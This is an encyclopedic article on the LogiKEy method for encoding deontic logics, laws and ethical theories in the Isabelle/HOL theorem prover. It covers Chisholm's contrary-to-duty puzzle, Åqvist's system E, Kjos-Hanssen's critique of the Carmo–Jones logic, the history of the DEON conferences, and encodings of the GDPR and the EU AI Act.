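# LogiKEy: automated deontic reasoning in higher-order logic and its links to the DEON conferences

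## Deontic logic, the DEON conferences and the origins of LogiKEy

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. Its name comes from the ancient Greek *déon*, meaning what is binding or proper. LogiKEy, short for "Logic and Knowledge Engineering Framework and Methodology", is a method for writing deontic logics, laws and ethical theories inside a general-purpose theorem prover, where software can test them for contradictions and unwanted consequences. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019) named the method and described it most fully in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, which the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published in 2020. They want to use such tools to control autonomous AI systems. The first logical difficulty they have to deal with is much older than LogiKEy and already appears in the simplest deontic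 logic.

### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic (SDL) adds one operator to ordinary propositional logic: Op, read "it ought to be that p". Prohibition and permission then need no operators of their own. Something is forbidden when its negation is obligatory (Fp = O¬p), and permitted when its negation is not obligatory (Pp = ¬O¬p). Two axioms govern the operator:

- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)
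- D: ¬(Op ∧ O¬p)

By axiom K, if p → q and p are both obligatory, then q is obligatory too. Axiom D rules out conflicts of duty, so nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. The two rules of inference are modus ponens (from p and p → q, infer q) and necessitation (from a theorem p, infer Op). Necessitation makes every logical truth obligatory, which is odd but harmless.

Logicians usually explain the operator using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Each world has a set of ideal worlds, in which everything is as it should be. Op is true at a world when p holds in all of its ideal worlds, and p is permitted when it holds in at least one of them. Axiom D corresponds to the requirement that the set is never empty. If it were empty, p and ¬p would both trivially hold in all of its members, so both would be obligatory.

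SDL is, as Benzmüller and colleagues write, "an unusually simple and elegant theory". But it divides worlds only into ideal and not ideal, so it cannot rank a bad world above a worse one, and much of what people say about duty concerns such comparisons.

### Chisholm's puzzle

In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle made of four sentences about a man and his neighbours:

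1. The man ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be the case that, if he goes, he tells them to expect him.
3. If he does not go, then he ought not to tell them to expect him.
4. He does not go.

The third sentence is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies once another obligation has been violated. Rules about fines, damages and apologies have the same form, so no logic for law can do without them. The four sentences sound consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. Write g for "he goes" and t for "he tells them", and SDL yields a contradiction in four steps:

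1. Og (first sentence)
2. O(g → t) (second sentence)
3. ¬g → O¬t (third sentence)
4. ¬g (fourth sentence)
5. Og → Ot (from 2, by K)
6. Ot (from 1 and 5)
7. O¬t (from 3 and 4)
8. Ot ∧ O¬t (from 6 and 7), which D forbids

In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a program that reasons in SDL will then derive any obligation. In *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning*, Benzmüller and Parent (2018) used automatic provers to derive a duty to kill one's boss from a data-protection case with the same structure.

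The obvious repairs fail, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains using a variant of the puzzle about a broken promise. If one drops axiom D, Ot and O¬t are both still derivable, and together they make everything obligatory. The formula t → (¬t → r) is a tautology for any r, so necessitation makes it obligatory, and two uses of K then give Or. The same argument with ¬r in place of r makes everything forbidden as well.

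One could instead rewrite one of the two conditionals so that both have the same form. If the second sentence becomes g → Ot, it follows from the fourth alone, because a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true. If the third becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from the first alone. Either change removes the contradiction, but the four sentences are then no longer independent. The promise variant raises a further problem, which philosophers call the pragmatic oddity. SDL, with or without D, implies that you ought to keep your promise and also apologise for breaking it.

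A better answer is to build the condition into the operator. The expression O(p/q) reads "given q, it ought to be that p". Bengt Hansson and Lennart Åqvist developed logics of this kind, and Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent (2019) trace the motivation to puzzles like Chisholm's. In Åqvist's system E, O(p/q) holds when all the best q-worlds are p-worlds, where "best" refers to a ranking that can have any number of grades. Suppose the worlds where the man goes and tells his neighbours rank highest, those where he stays at home and keeps quiet come second, and the rest come last. Then he ought to go; given that he goes, he ought to tell them; and given that he stays at home, he ought not to tell them. All of this remains true in a world where he stays at home, so the four sentences are consistent. The seventh step no longer works, because system E does not yield an unconditional O¬t from O(¬t/¬g)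 and the fact ¬g.

This leaves open what the man at home ought to do now. José Carmo and Andrew Jones designed their logic of conditional obligation to answer that question too, by separating ideal from actual obligations. Ideally, the man ought to go and tell his neighbours. Once it is settled that he will not go, he actually ought to keep quiet. These obligations do not contradict each other because they use different operators. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the solution with meeting a demanding list of requirements, including consistency, independence of the four sentences and freedom from the pragmatic oddity. It also reports two objections. The word "ought" does not seem to change its meaning between the two obligations, and Carmo and Jones leave unclear which kind of obligation should guide action, given that nobody can comply with both.

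Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, explains obligation without ranking worlds. It starts from an explicit list of norms, each a pair (a, b) meaning "if a then b", and derives obligations as output from facts given as input. Chisholm's norms become (⊤, g), (g, t) and (¬g, ¬t), where ⊤ is a condition that always holds, and the input is ¬g. In the simplest version, a norm applies when its condition follows from the facts. The first and third norms therefore apply and the second does not, so the output contains a duty to go and a duty to keep quiet. These duties are consistent, although the pair is about as awkward as the pragmatic oddity.

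This approach is also useful in law because it can handle rules that define a concept, such as "property", alongside rules that require or forbid something, and conclusions that hold only until an exception turns up. The Luxembourg group from which LogiKEy came favoured it. Yet in a short 2018 paper, *A Deontic Logic Reasoning Infrastructure*, Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre conceded that there was no agreement on the best deontic logic and that the answer might depend on the application. They proposed a workbench for trying out and comparing the candidates.

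### Provers, model finders and higher-order logic

The workbench consists mostly of software that other people had already written. In a proof assistant, a person writes definitions, axioms and proofs in a formal language, and the program checks each step. An automatic prover takes some axioms and a conjecture and searches for a proof unaided. A model finder looks for a small imaginary situation in which all the axioms are true. If the conjecture is false in that situation, the situation is a counterexample that the user can inspect.

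Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant that LogiKEy's developers mainly use, supports both kinds of search. Its Sledgehammer tool passes a question to a collection of outside provers, and Isabelle can then check any proof they return. Its model finder is Nitpick. A user who has entered a set of norms can use Nitpick to show that they are consistent by finding a model, and Sledgehammer to show that a particular obligation follows from them. The user learns little when a tool returns nothing, because a prover may have run out of time and Nitpick searches only finite models. In a master's thesis on a logic of agency, P. Meder's search found no models or counterexamples because the logic requires infinite models.

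First-order logic, the kind that most textbooks teach, can quantify over individuals, as in "every company that holds personal data". Higher-order logic (HOL) can also quantify over properties and functions, so it can express, for instance, Leibniz's principle that two things are identical if they share every property. Each expression has a type. In the version that goes back to Alonzo Church, i is the type of individuals, o the type of truth values, and i → o the type of properties of individuals. The types prevent paradoxes such as those about properties that apply to themselves.

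HOL is a good host for other logics because its individuals can be anything, including possible worlds. A sentence of SDL is true in some worlds and false in others, so one can treat it as a property of worlds, of type i → o. The operator O maps one such property to another. HOL can express such functions, so a user can define O in HOL and apply Sledgehammer and Nitpick to the result.

The drawback is that HOL is undecidable, so no procedure can settle every question in it. Researchers in knowledge representation, who tend to prefer small and efficient formalisms, often object to HOL on this ground. Benzmüller and colleagues reply that first-order logic is undecidable too, and that a decidable problem, such as one in propositional modal logic, stays decidable after translation. The provers behind Isabelle can then pass it to specialised solvers. This answers the objection in principle for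 the simple logics. For richer ones, Benzmüller and colleagues acknowledge that only trials can show how fast the provers are.

### The DEON conferences

The DEON conference series began as a workshop on deontic logic in computer science, held in Amsterdam on 11–13 December 1991. John-Jules Meyer of the Vrije Universiteit chaired the programme committee. DEON's record of the workshop lists papers on computer security policies, database integrity, fault-tolerant programs, contracts and the representation of law. Åqvist, Jones and Carmo, whose systems LogiKEy would later encode, all contributed. Åqvist sat on the programme committee, Jones co-wrote two of the papers, and Carmo co-wrote one on contractual obligations.

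Most of the founders were computer scientists, according to the Vienna Center for Logic and Algorithms' *Call for Bids* (2025), and researchers from philosophy, legal theory and linguistics have since joined them. The titles of the proceedings changed accordingly. The dblp computer-science bibliography's page *International Conference on Deontic Logic and Normative Systems (DEON)* shows "conference" replacing "workshop" in 2008 and "and Normative Systems" replacing "in Computer Science" in 2014. The meetings take place roughly every two years, though the 2020 edition was postponed to July 2021 and held online.

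The organisers of the Utrecht meeting on 3–6 July 2018 chose the special theme "Deontic reasoning for responsible AI". In their call for papers, preserved in PhilEvents' *14th International Conference on Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, they described responsible AI as a new and important application area for deontic logic. They invited work on machine ethics and on checking and proving that artificial agents and their designs are responsible. The 17th conference took place at TU Wien in Vienna on 1–3 July 2025, and van Berkel, Ciabattoni and Horty (2025) edited its proceedings, *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*. The next conference, the first in Asia, is due to take place in Hangzhou from 29 June to 1 July 2027 under the theme "Normativity under Uncertainty", as announced in PhilEvents' *18th International Conference on Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*. One of its hosts is a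 joint laboratory of Zhejiang University and the University of Luxembourg.

Leendert van der Torre and Xavier Parent, two of LogiKEy's three authors, have both co-edited DEON proceedings. Van der Torre, a professor at Luxembourg since 2006, co-edited the 2008 and 2023 volumes, and Parent the 2014 volume. dblp also lists a paper they wrote with Maya Olszewski on permission in input/output logic for the 2021 meeting. The third author, Christoph Benzmüller, came from automated theorem proving, and his documented contribution to the conferences is a paper at Utrecht.

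### From modal logic to LogiKEy

Benzmüller's part in this history began around 2007 with Leo-II, an automatic prover for HOL. Most of the field was then working on first-order and propositional logic. Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto (2026) recall in *Many Logics, One Methodology* that encoding other logics in HOL began as a side initiative of the Leo-II project. Benzmüller's first paper on it, written with Lawrence Paulson, dealt with multimodal logic, which has several operators like "necessarily". Encodings of conditional, many-valued and free logics followed, as did one of a logic for access control.

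The method succeeded in metaphysics before anyone applied it to norms. Leo-II detected a previously unnoticed inconsistency in Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God, and provers confirmed every step of Dana Scott's amended version. Benzmüller and colleagues cite the success of this earlier work as a core motivation for moving on to law and ethics. It gives fair reason to expect that the provers can handle difficult logics, but statutes are longer than the metaphysical arguments and often vague.

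Carmo and Jones's dyadic deontic logic was the first deontic logic to get substantial treatment. Benzmüller, Farjami, Parent and van der Torre (2017) presented a version at a workshop in Belgrade, in *Implementation of Carmo and Jones Dyadic Deontic Logic in Isabelle/HOL*. By March 2018, Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent (2018) had proved in *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* that the encoding is faithful, meaning that a formula is valid in the original logic exactly when its encoding is valid in HOL.

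The same three authors presented the result in Utrecht that July. *A Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent, 2018) won the John-Jules Meyer Best Paper Award, named after the 1991 programme chair. For lack of space, the conference version only sketched the proofs. The paper combined a theorem about an encoding with an implementation of that encoding, which suited the year's theme, and the award shows that deontic logicians took the approach seriously. The paper did not test whether such a reasoner could govern a machine.

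The 2020 article gathered these separate studies into one method. Its authors put three questions to anyone who wants to experiment with ethical and legal theories: which formal framework to choose, which methodology to apply, and which tools to consult. Their framework is HOL, and their tools are Isabelle/HOL and Leo-III, the successor of Leo-II. The methodology is LogiKEy proper, and it divides the work into three layers:

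- L1 holds the logics and combinations of logics, such as system E or the Carmo–Jones logic. The main test at this layer is a proof of faithfulness.
- L2 holds legal and ethical theories, for example a data-protection regulation, written in a logic from L1.
- L3 holds applications, such as a component that checks what an autonomous system intends to do against a theory from L2.

Each layer imports what it needs from the one beneath, and work can begin at any of them. If a theory at L2 needs a kind of quantifier or a notion of time that the chosen logic lacks, or if its norms become contradictory, as Chisholm's do in SDL, the developer returns to L1 and alters or replaces the logic. For example, David Fuenmayor and Benzmüller began at L2 with a moral argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. Because the argument concerns what "I" must claim for myself, they returned to L1 and combined the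 Carmo–Jones logic with a logic of context-dependent expressions.

In their 2018 experiments, Benzmüller and Parent switched from standard deontic logic (SDL) to the Carmo–Jones logic by importing a different file, without changing the encoded norms. Changing the logic after encoding the norms would usually mean starting again.

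## How a logic of obligation is encoded and checked

A file that encodes a deontic logic consists mostly of definitions, so Benzmüller and Parent could exchange one logic for another by importing a different file. Each definition gives the meaning of one operator in higher-order logic (HOL), and existing HOL provers carry out the proofs. Logicians call this kind of encoding a shallow embedding.

### Formulas as functions

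In a shallow embedding, a formula is a function that takes a possible world and returns true if the formula holds there and false otherwise. In a deep embedding, a formula is a piece of data, such as a tree with an operator at the top and its arguments below, and a separate definition works through the tree to compute a truth value. Deep embeddings are useful for proving things about formulas as expressions. But such proofs usually need induction, which hinders automatic provers, so Benzmüller and colleagues prefer shallow embeddings in the 2020 article.

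The definitions use lambda notation, in which λx. x + 1 is the function that takes x and returns x + 1. Applying it to 3 means replacing x with 3, which gives 3 + 1. Write φ w for "φ holds at world w", and R w v for "v is one of the ideal worlds of w". Two operators of standard deontic logic (SDL) then have these definitions:

- AND = λφ. λψ. λw. (φ w ∧ ψ w)
- O = λφ. λw. ∀v. (R w v → φ v)

The formula O(p AND q) turns into a statement of HOL in four steps:

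1. By the definition of AND, p AND q is the function λu. (p u ∧ q u).
2. Putting this function in place of φ in the definition of O gives λw. ∀v. (R w v → (λu. (p u ∧ q u)) v).
3. Applying the inner function to v gives λw. ∀v. (R w v → (p v ∧ q v)).
4. A formula is valid when it is true at every world, so the question for the prover is whether ∀w. ∀v. (R w v → (p v ∧ q v)).

The last line no longer contains a deontic operator. Isabelle carries out these steps in the background, so the user can keep typing and reading O(p AND q). Axiom K and the rule of necessitation follow from the definitions alone, and axiom D follows once the user postulates that every world has at least one ideal world. Adding quantifiers such as "every company" takes only a few more lines because HOL already has its own.

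### System E in thirty lines

The 2020 article uses Åqvist's system E as its worked example because its authors had completed, for that logic, every step they foresee at layer L1. They had written the embedding, proved it faithful and tried it on contrary-to-duty problems.

A model of system E contains a betterness relation between worlds, where s ⪰ t means that s is at least as good as t. The best q-worlds are those at least as good as every q-world:

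opt(q) = {s : q holds at s, and s ⪰ t for every t at which q holds}

O(p/q) is true when p holds throughout opt(q). With R now standing for ⪰, the definition in HOL is:

O(p/q) = λx. ∀w. ((q w ∧ ∀y. (q y → R w y)) → p w)

The part before the last arrow means that w is a best q-world. The variable x, which stands for the world of evaluation, does not appear after the first dot. All worlds share one ranking, so a conditional obligation is true either at every world or at none.

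The complete Isabelle file has about 30 lines. It declares a type of worlds and the relation R, and defines the connectives, the quantifiers, conditional obligation and validity. An unconditional obligation Op is short for O(p/⊤). The file contains no axioms about R, and Nitpick confirms that the file is consistent.

R can be any relation, so there may be no best q-world. In that case, O(p/q) and O(¬p/q) are both vacuously true. Åqvist's stronger system F rules this out by requiring a best q-world whenever q is possible. Parent and Benzmüller (2024), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, encode system F and other extensions. They also try an alternative definition, on which a world is best if no other is strictly better. Suppose there are only two q-worlds and neither is at least as good as the other. On Åqvist's definition, neither is best, so everything is obligatory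 given q. On the alternative, both are best, so only what holds in both is obligatory. System E has the same theorems under either definition, but the obligations in a particular case can differ, so anyone encoding a law has to choose between them.

### Faithfulness

With ⌊φ⌋ for the HOL translation of φ, the faithfulness theorem for system E reads:

φ is valid in system E if and only if ∀w. ⌊φ⌋ w is valid in HOL.

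*Åqvist's Dyadic Deontic Logic E in HOL* (Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent, 2019) proves that the embedding is faithful by converting models of system E into models of HOL and back. Worlds become individuals and the betterness relation becomes R. An induction on the structure of φ then shows that φ holds at a world exactly when its HOL translation ⌊φ⌋ returns true for that world. A counterexample in either logic can therefore be converted into a counterexample in the other. The HOL models are Henkin models, a class broad enough for complete proof procedures to exist. By Gödel's results, no such procedure exists for standard models.

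This theorem ensures that a sound prover cannot derive an obligation that system E does not support, and that every theorem of system E remains a theorem after translation. It does not guarantee that a prover will finish in time, and it covers only propositional system E, not the quantifiers that the Isabelle file adds. It also does not address whether system E gives a correct account of obligation.

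The file ends with a small experiment on the logic itself. It concerns an axiom that the philosopher David Lewis called CV:

(O(p/q) ∧ ¬O(¬r/q)) → O(p/q ∧ r)

CV is the principle that if p is obligatory and r is permitted given q, then p is still obligatory given both q and r. Isabelle proves CV from the assumption that betterness is transitive, and the proof is short. Since r is permitted given q, r holds in some best q-world b. Any best world a among those where both q and r hold is at least as good as b, and b is at least as good as every q-world. By transitivity, a is also at least as good as every q-world. So a is a best q-world, and p holds there because p is obligatory given q.

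Nitpick refuted the converse with a model in which CV holds and the betterness relation is not transitive. The query assumed CV for only one fixed choice of p, q and r, not for all of them, but the conclusion is still correct. If no world counts as at least as good as itself, no world is ever best and every conditional obligation holds trivially. Nothing is then permitted, so every instance of CV is true, whether or not the relation is transitive. Parent and Benzmüller later ran similar tests for other properties of the relation, and they too automated only the direction from the property to the axiom.

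### The Carmo–Jones logic

The embedding that won the prize at DEON in 2018 is of Carmo and Jones's logic, which uses a function, ob, instead of a ranking. The function takes a context, which is a set of worlds, and returns the propositions that are obligatory in that context. A proposition is also a set of worlds, those in which it is true. O(p/q) is true when the set of p-worlds is one of the propositions that ob returns for the set of q-worlds.

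Actual obligations depend on the worlds that are still open. The man actually ought to do p when p is obligatory given those worlds and he could still fail to do it. Ideal obligations work the same way, but use the wider set of worlds that were potentially open.

The definition of O(p/q) in HOL is very short: λx. ob q p. Most of the content is in the axioms, which the user has to postulate. Three concern the open worlds and five concern ob. With the letters that Carmo and Jones use, the five are:

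- (a) An impossible proposition is never obligatory.
- (b) Whether a proposition is obligatory in a context depends only on the worlds in that context.
- (c) If several propositions are obligatory in a context and can all be true together there, their conjunction is obligatory too.
- (d) If Y is obligatory in context X, then "if X, then Y" is obligatory in any wider context.
- (e) If Z is obligatory in a context, it stays obligatory in any narrower context where it can still be true.

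Benzmüller and colleagues show that a formula is valid in the Carmo–Jones logic exactly when its translation follows in HOL from these eight axioms. They describe the result as the first theorem prover for this logic. When they entered Chisholm's four sentences, Nitpick showed that the sentences are consistent by finding a model with two worlds. The man both goes and tells his neighbours in one world, and does neither in the current world.

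### A flaw in the encoded logic

The mathematician Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen had by then been criticising these axioms for two decades. His 1996 term paper *Models of the Chisholm set* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2016), written at the University of Oslo with Jones as adviser, gives a counterexample in which (e) conflicts with the other conditions. Condition (c) was stronger then and let one conjoin obligations even when they could not all be met. Carmo and Jones replied in 2002 that (c) should be weakened to the form above.

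That was not enough. *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2017) showed this with an argument that does not use (c). Let g be "the man goes" and h be something unrelated, such as "he wears a hat". All four combinations of g and h are possible.

1. g is obligatory.
2. Given g ∨ ¬h, g is obligatory, because (e) carries the duty into the narrower context.
3. "If g ∨ ¬h, then g" is obligatory, by (d). This is equivalent to g ∨ h.
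4. Given ¬g, g ∨ h is obligatory, by (e) again.
5. Given ¬g, h is obligatory, by (b), since g is false throughout this context.

So if the man stays at home, he ought to wear a hat, a conclusion Kjos-Hanssen calls "patently absurd". The same steps with ¬h in place of h show that he also ought not to wear one. Under the strong form of (c), the two duties would combine into a duty to do the impossible, which (a) rules out. The weak form avoids this contradiction, but both duties remain.

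In *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (April 2026), Kjos-Hanssen derived a more general theorem from (a), (b), (d) and (e) and checked it in Lean, a proof assistant unrelated to Isabelle. If A is obligatory in some context, and B can be true there without A, then B is obligatory once A is false. One violated duty therefore makes every remaining possibility obligatory, which Kjos-Hanssen calls conditional explosion.

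The conditions in the DEON embedding include all four of these, so the explosion is a theorem of the encoded logic. It does not show up in Nitpick's model of Chisholm's case because that model has only one world in which the man stays at home. It appears when the model has a third world, where he stays at home but tells his neighbours that he is coming. Given that he does not go, he then ought to tell them by the theorem and ought not to by Chisholm's third sentence. If it is settled that he will not go but still open whether he tells them, both are actual obligations. The four sentences remain consistent, but the man can no longer use the logic to decide what to do.

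Carmo and Jones published another version in *Carmo and Jones' logic for contrary-to-duty obligations revised* (2022). Kjos-Hanssen's objection to it uses (b), (e) and a further condition, (f), which says that if something is obligatory in each of two contexts, it is obligatory in their union. Suppose James takes an exam graded from A to F. Given that he gets an A or a B, it ought to be an A, and given that he gets a C or a D, it ought to be a C. By (b), "A or C" is obligatory in both contexts, so by (f) it is obligatory given any grade from A to D. By (e) it is still obligatory given B, C or D, because a C can still make it true. An A is not possible given those grades, so by (b) James ought to get a C, even though a B is available.

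The DEON embedding does not list (f), but (f) follows from its other conditions. Condition (d) turns each of the two obligations into a conditional obligation in the union of the contexts, and (c) allows them to be conjoined. The reasoning in the exam example therefore also works in the embedding.

| Version of the logic | Conditions on ob | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1997, strongest form | (a), (b), strong (c), (d), (e) | At most one world is forbidden, and the only real duty is to avoid it |
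| 2013 | (a), (b), weak (c), (d), (e) | Conditional explosion |
| DEON embedding, 2018 | Same as 2013 | Conditional explosion |
| 2022 | Include (b), (e), (f) | A C is obligatory given B, C or D |

All of these results depend on (e), which carries duties over to narrower contexts too easily, as a comparison with system E shows. Under CV, a duty carries over if at least one of the best worlds remains, whereas (e) requires only that some world satisfying the duty remains, however bad it is. In the exam example, the duty "A or C" still holds once an A is ruled out, because a C is still possible. If the grades are ranked from A to F in system E, James ought to get a B given B, C or D, as one would expect.

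In the 2017 article, Kjos-Hanssen traced the conflict to two ideas of obligation. A proposition can count as obligatory in a context if it is true in all of that context's ideal worlds, which fits (d), or only if it is true in exactly those worlds, which fits (e). Kjos-Hanssen proposed separating the two as weak and strong obligation, and weakening (e) for weak obligation much as CV does.

The episode confirms that a faithful encoding preserves a logic's defects. Isabelle would have correctly accepted the absurd conclusions as theorems, because they follow from the axioms. The DEON paper, which appeared a year after Kjos-Hanssen's article, describes the logic as immune to the known contrary-to-duty paradoxes and does not cite the article. The 2020 article mentions it in one sentence, as a limitation. Computers did help to expose the flaw. Kjos-Hanssen found the main argument for the exam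 example by studying the output of a script in the algebra program Maple. The University of Hawaii's page *“A new approach to contrary-to-duty obligations” characterized* also mentions a master's project by Jake Fennick to implement the 2017 article in Isabelle. An encoded logic is easy to test for such flaws by computer, as long as the tests cover more than consistency.

### Input/output logic

Input/output logic does not fit the method as readily. Its norms are pairs, and a pair is not true or false at a world, so there is no obvious way to encode it as a function from worlds to truth values. By 2020 the group had made first experiments in Isabelle/HOL with the two simplest ways of deriving output, called simple-minded and basic. Benzmüller and colleagues see another route through recent variants of input/output logic, some of which are related to modal logics whose semantics resembles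 the function ob. Earlier work had already embedded logics of that kind. The Luxembourg group favoured input/output logic for law, but it is less developed in LogiKEy than system E or the Carmo–Jones logic.

### Checking faithfulness by machine

The faithfulness proofs described so far are on paper, although the project's purpose is to have computers check reasoning. Benzmüller and colleagues acknowledge this gap in *Many Logics, One Methodology*. A shallow embedding alone is not enough to check faithfulness in HOL, because the original formulas are not HOL objects that can be compared with their translations.

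Benzmüller (2025), in *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL*, solved this for propositional modal logic by placing a deep embedding next to the shallow one in Isabelle. A function translates each formula's syntax tree into its shallow counterpart, and Isabelle proves by induction, with almost no human help, that the two always have the same truth value. A formula depends explicitly on the whole model in the "maximal" shallow version, but only on the world in the "minimal" version, which LogiKEy normally uses.

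The same paper compares how well the tools perform with each embedding. Sledgehammer found proofs for 36 of 38 valid statements with the minimal shallow embedding, 34 with the maximal one and 33 with the deep one. Nitpick found counterexamples to all five invalid statements with the minimal and deep embeddings, and to four with the maximal one. The differences favour the minimal embedding, but they are small and the logic is simple.

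In *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL*, Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026) extended the method to modal logic with quantifiers over individuals. Their formulas have only countably many variables, which cannot name every individual in an uncountable domain, so the simple induction did not cover such domains. They therefore formalised a version of the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, by which every model contains a countable one that preserves the truth of formulas. With this theorem, Isabelle could verify faithfulness for domains of any size. The result assumes that the same individuals exist in every world, and the language has no identity symbol.

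Faithfulness has thus been machine-checked for propositional modal logic and for this form of first-order modal logic. The propositional result also covers SDL, because it holds for each model separately and SDL only restricts which models count. For system E and the Carmo–Jones logic, the proofs are still only on paper. They are inductions of much the same kind, so mechanising them looks feasible, and Benzmüller and colleagues call extending this work to further logics a high priority.

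## What the provers found in laws and ethical theories

Laws and ethical theories belong to LogiKEy's second layer, L2. In the process Benzmüller and colleagues describe, the developer first chooses a theory, decides how much detail the application needs, and lists the basic notions, quantifiers and modalities in the text, such as "must", "necessarily" or "before". These determine which logic to import from L1. The developer then writes out the theory, running the tools regularly to catch slow proofs and mistakes early. Finally, the developer explores what the theory implies, which can produce surprising results. For instance, provers confirmed that Gödel's axioms for the existence of God imply that there are no contingent truths.

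The same article lists six tasks for a reasoner, some of which need a prover and others a model finder:

| Task | Question | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance checking | Does a situation or intended action comply with the norms? | Prover |
| Non-compliance analysis | If not, why not? | Model finder |
| Entailment checking | Does a given obligation follow from the norms? | Prover |
| Non-entailment analysis | If not, why not? | Model finder |
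| Consistency checking | Can all the norms hold together? | Model finder |
| Inconsistency analysis | If not, which of them conflict? | Prover |

In Isabelle, Sledgehammer looks for proofs and Nitpick looks for models. Parent and Benzmüller found Nitpick's answers easier to understand because it displays the whole model, whereas Sledgehammer lists the axioms and lemmas it used without giving the derivation.

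### A data-protection case

The main legal example in the 2020 article comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data. Peter is a European, so the GDPR protects his data. Write l for "the company processes Peter's data lawfully" and e for "the company erases them". In standard deontic logic (SDL), the case is:

1. Ol (the GDPR requires lawful processing)
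2. ¬l → Oe (the GDPR requires the company to erase data it has processed unlawfully)
3. O(l → ¬e) (under an agreement with the customer, the company has to keep data it processes lawfully)
4. ¬l (the company has processed the data unlawfully)

The clash follows as in Chisholm's puzzle:

5. Ol → O¬e (from 3, by K)
6. O¬e (from 1 and 5)
7. Oe (from 2 and 4)
8. Oe ∧ O¬e (from 6 and 7), which D forbids

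Isabelle proved that the company ought to erase the data and that it ought to keep them. Nitpick found no model, and a prover derived the contradiction within a few milliseconds. Sledgehammer also proved that someone ought to kill Mary, who has nothing to do with the case. That proof does not use axiom D, so it would still hold if D were dropped.

In system E, the norms become O(l/⊤), O(e/¬l) and O(¬e/l), again leaving out the condition that the GDPR protects the data. Three worlds, ranked from best to worst, are enough for a model:

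- w1: the company processes the data lawfully and keeps them.
- w2: it processes them unlawfully and erases them.
- w3: it processes them unlawfully and keeps them.

The best world overall is w1, where the processing is lawful, so O(l/⊤) is true. The best unlawful world is w2, where the company erases the data, so O(e/¬l) is true. In w1, the only lawful world, the company keeps the data, so O(¬e/l) is true. If w3 is the actual world, ¬l is true as well. Nobody needs to kill Mary in w1, so the duty to kill her no longer follows. Nitpick likewise found a model of the encoded norms and a counterexample to that duty.

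But the unconditional duty to erase the data does not follow either. Oe is false in this model because the company keeps the data in w1. In System E, the opposite duty, O¬e, holds in every model of these norms. Any best world is lawful by the first norm, so it is also one of the best lawful worlds, where the company keeps the data by the third norm. The unconditional duty to keep the data therefore holds even for a company that has broken the law.

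The published file for system E does not include this query. The SDL file has queries about whether the company should erase the data and whether it should keep them, but the system E file covers only consistency, contradiction and Mary. The experiment establishes that a violation no longer makes everything obligatory. Benzmüller and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that a machine can reason about violated norms while it is running. To get the right answer, however, someone has to notice the violation and ask what is obligatory given ¬l, and the answer is then simply the second norm.

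### The EU AI Act and the wild-animal cases

A whole statute is much harder to encode than three norms. Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, a paper with Benzmüller, examined the EU's law on artificial intelligence to find out which logics it would need. Repeated reading of the Act turned up these elements:

- obligations, prohibitions and permissions, usually marked by "shall", "shall not" and "may"
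- contrary-to-duty obligations, such as a provider's duty to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system that fails the requirements
- duties of particular agents, such as providers or importers
- beliefs, since the provider's duty applies when it has "reason to consider" that the system fails
- time, since importers have to check a system before they put it on the market
- exceptions, such as those to the ban on real-time biometric identification by the police
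- vague or graded expressions, such as "to the extent to which"

A single sentence can combine several of these. Under Article 36, for example, if an authority concludes that an organisation it has approved to assess AI systems "no longer meets the requirements", the authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw the approval. One agent's failure creates a duty for another, and the rule depends on time and on what the authority believes.

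Lawniczak's experiments covered only obligations, prohibitions, permissions, contrary-to-duty obligations and agency. The largest piece of law encoded was part of Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which prohibits manipulative systems, systems that exploit vulnerable people, and social scoring. Lawniczak encoded it in both SDL and the Carmo–Jones logic, and tested it on an invented AI system. Sledgehammer proved the expected conclusion from the full description of the system. When Lawniczak left out part of the description, Nitpick correctly found a counterexample.

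The tests passed even though the encoding differs from the law. The encoded rule on social scoring applies only to systems that public authorities use, or that others use on their behalf, so it would not cover a system that a private company uses for its own purposes. The text of Article 5 that Lawniczak quotes contains no such restriction. The tools cannot detect this kind of error because they compare formulas only with other formulas.

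Lawniczak used the Carmo–Jones logic for contrary-to-duty obligations. In one example, high-risk systems ought to conform to the Act, and if a system does not conform, the importer ought to keep it off the market. Lawniczak added a third norm to complete Chisholm's pattern, that the importer ought not to keep a conforming system off the market. The Act does not contain this norm. In a similar case, Lawniczak concedes that "need not" might be a better reading than "must not". Nitpick found a model of the norms together with a non-conforming system. Isabelle proved that the importer ought to keep that system off the market, and Nitpick refuted the opposite duty.

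These answers are right, but the encoding still uses the version of the logic that Kjos-Hanssen criticised. His theorem implies that if a non-conforming system can be on the market, then it ought to be, given its non-conformity. Lawniczak did not test for this conditional obligation.

Agency caused the most difficulty. Lawniczak encoded a logic by Kees van Berkel and Tim Lyon that combines time and obligation with a "seeing to it that" (STIT) operator, which expresses that an agent brings something about. Sledgehammer proved most of the logic's axioms and Nitpick refuted none, but Nitpick could not find a model to show that the encoding was consistent.

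The reason is that all the logic's models are infinite, and Nitpick can find only finite ones. Every world has a later one, whatever is later than a later world is itself later, and no world is later than itself. In a finite model, moving repeatedly to a later world would eventually lead back to a world already visited, which would then be later than itself. The same problem had arisen several years before with Meder's logic, a different temporal STIT logic due to Emiliano Lorini. Developers working with such logics cannot use Nitpick, which does half the tasks in the table above.

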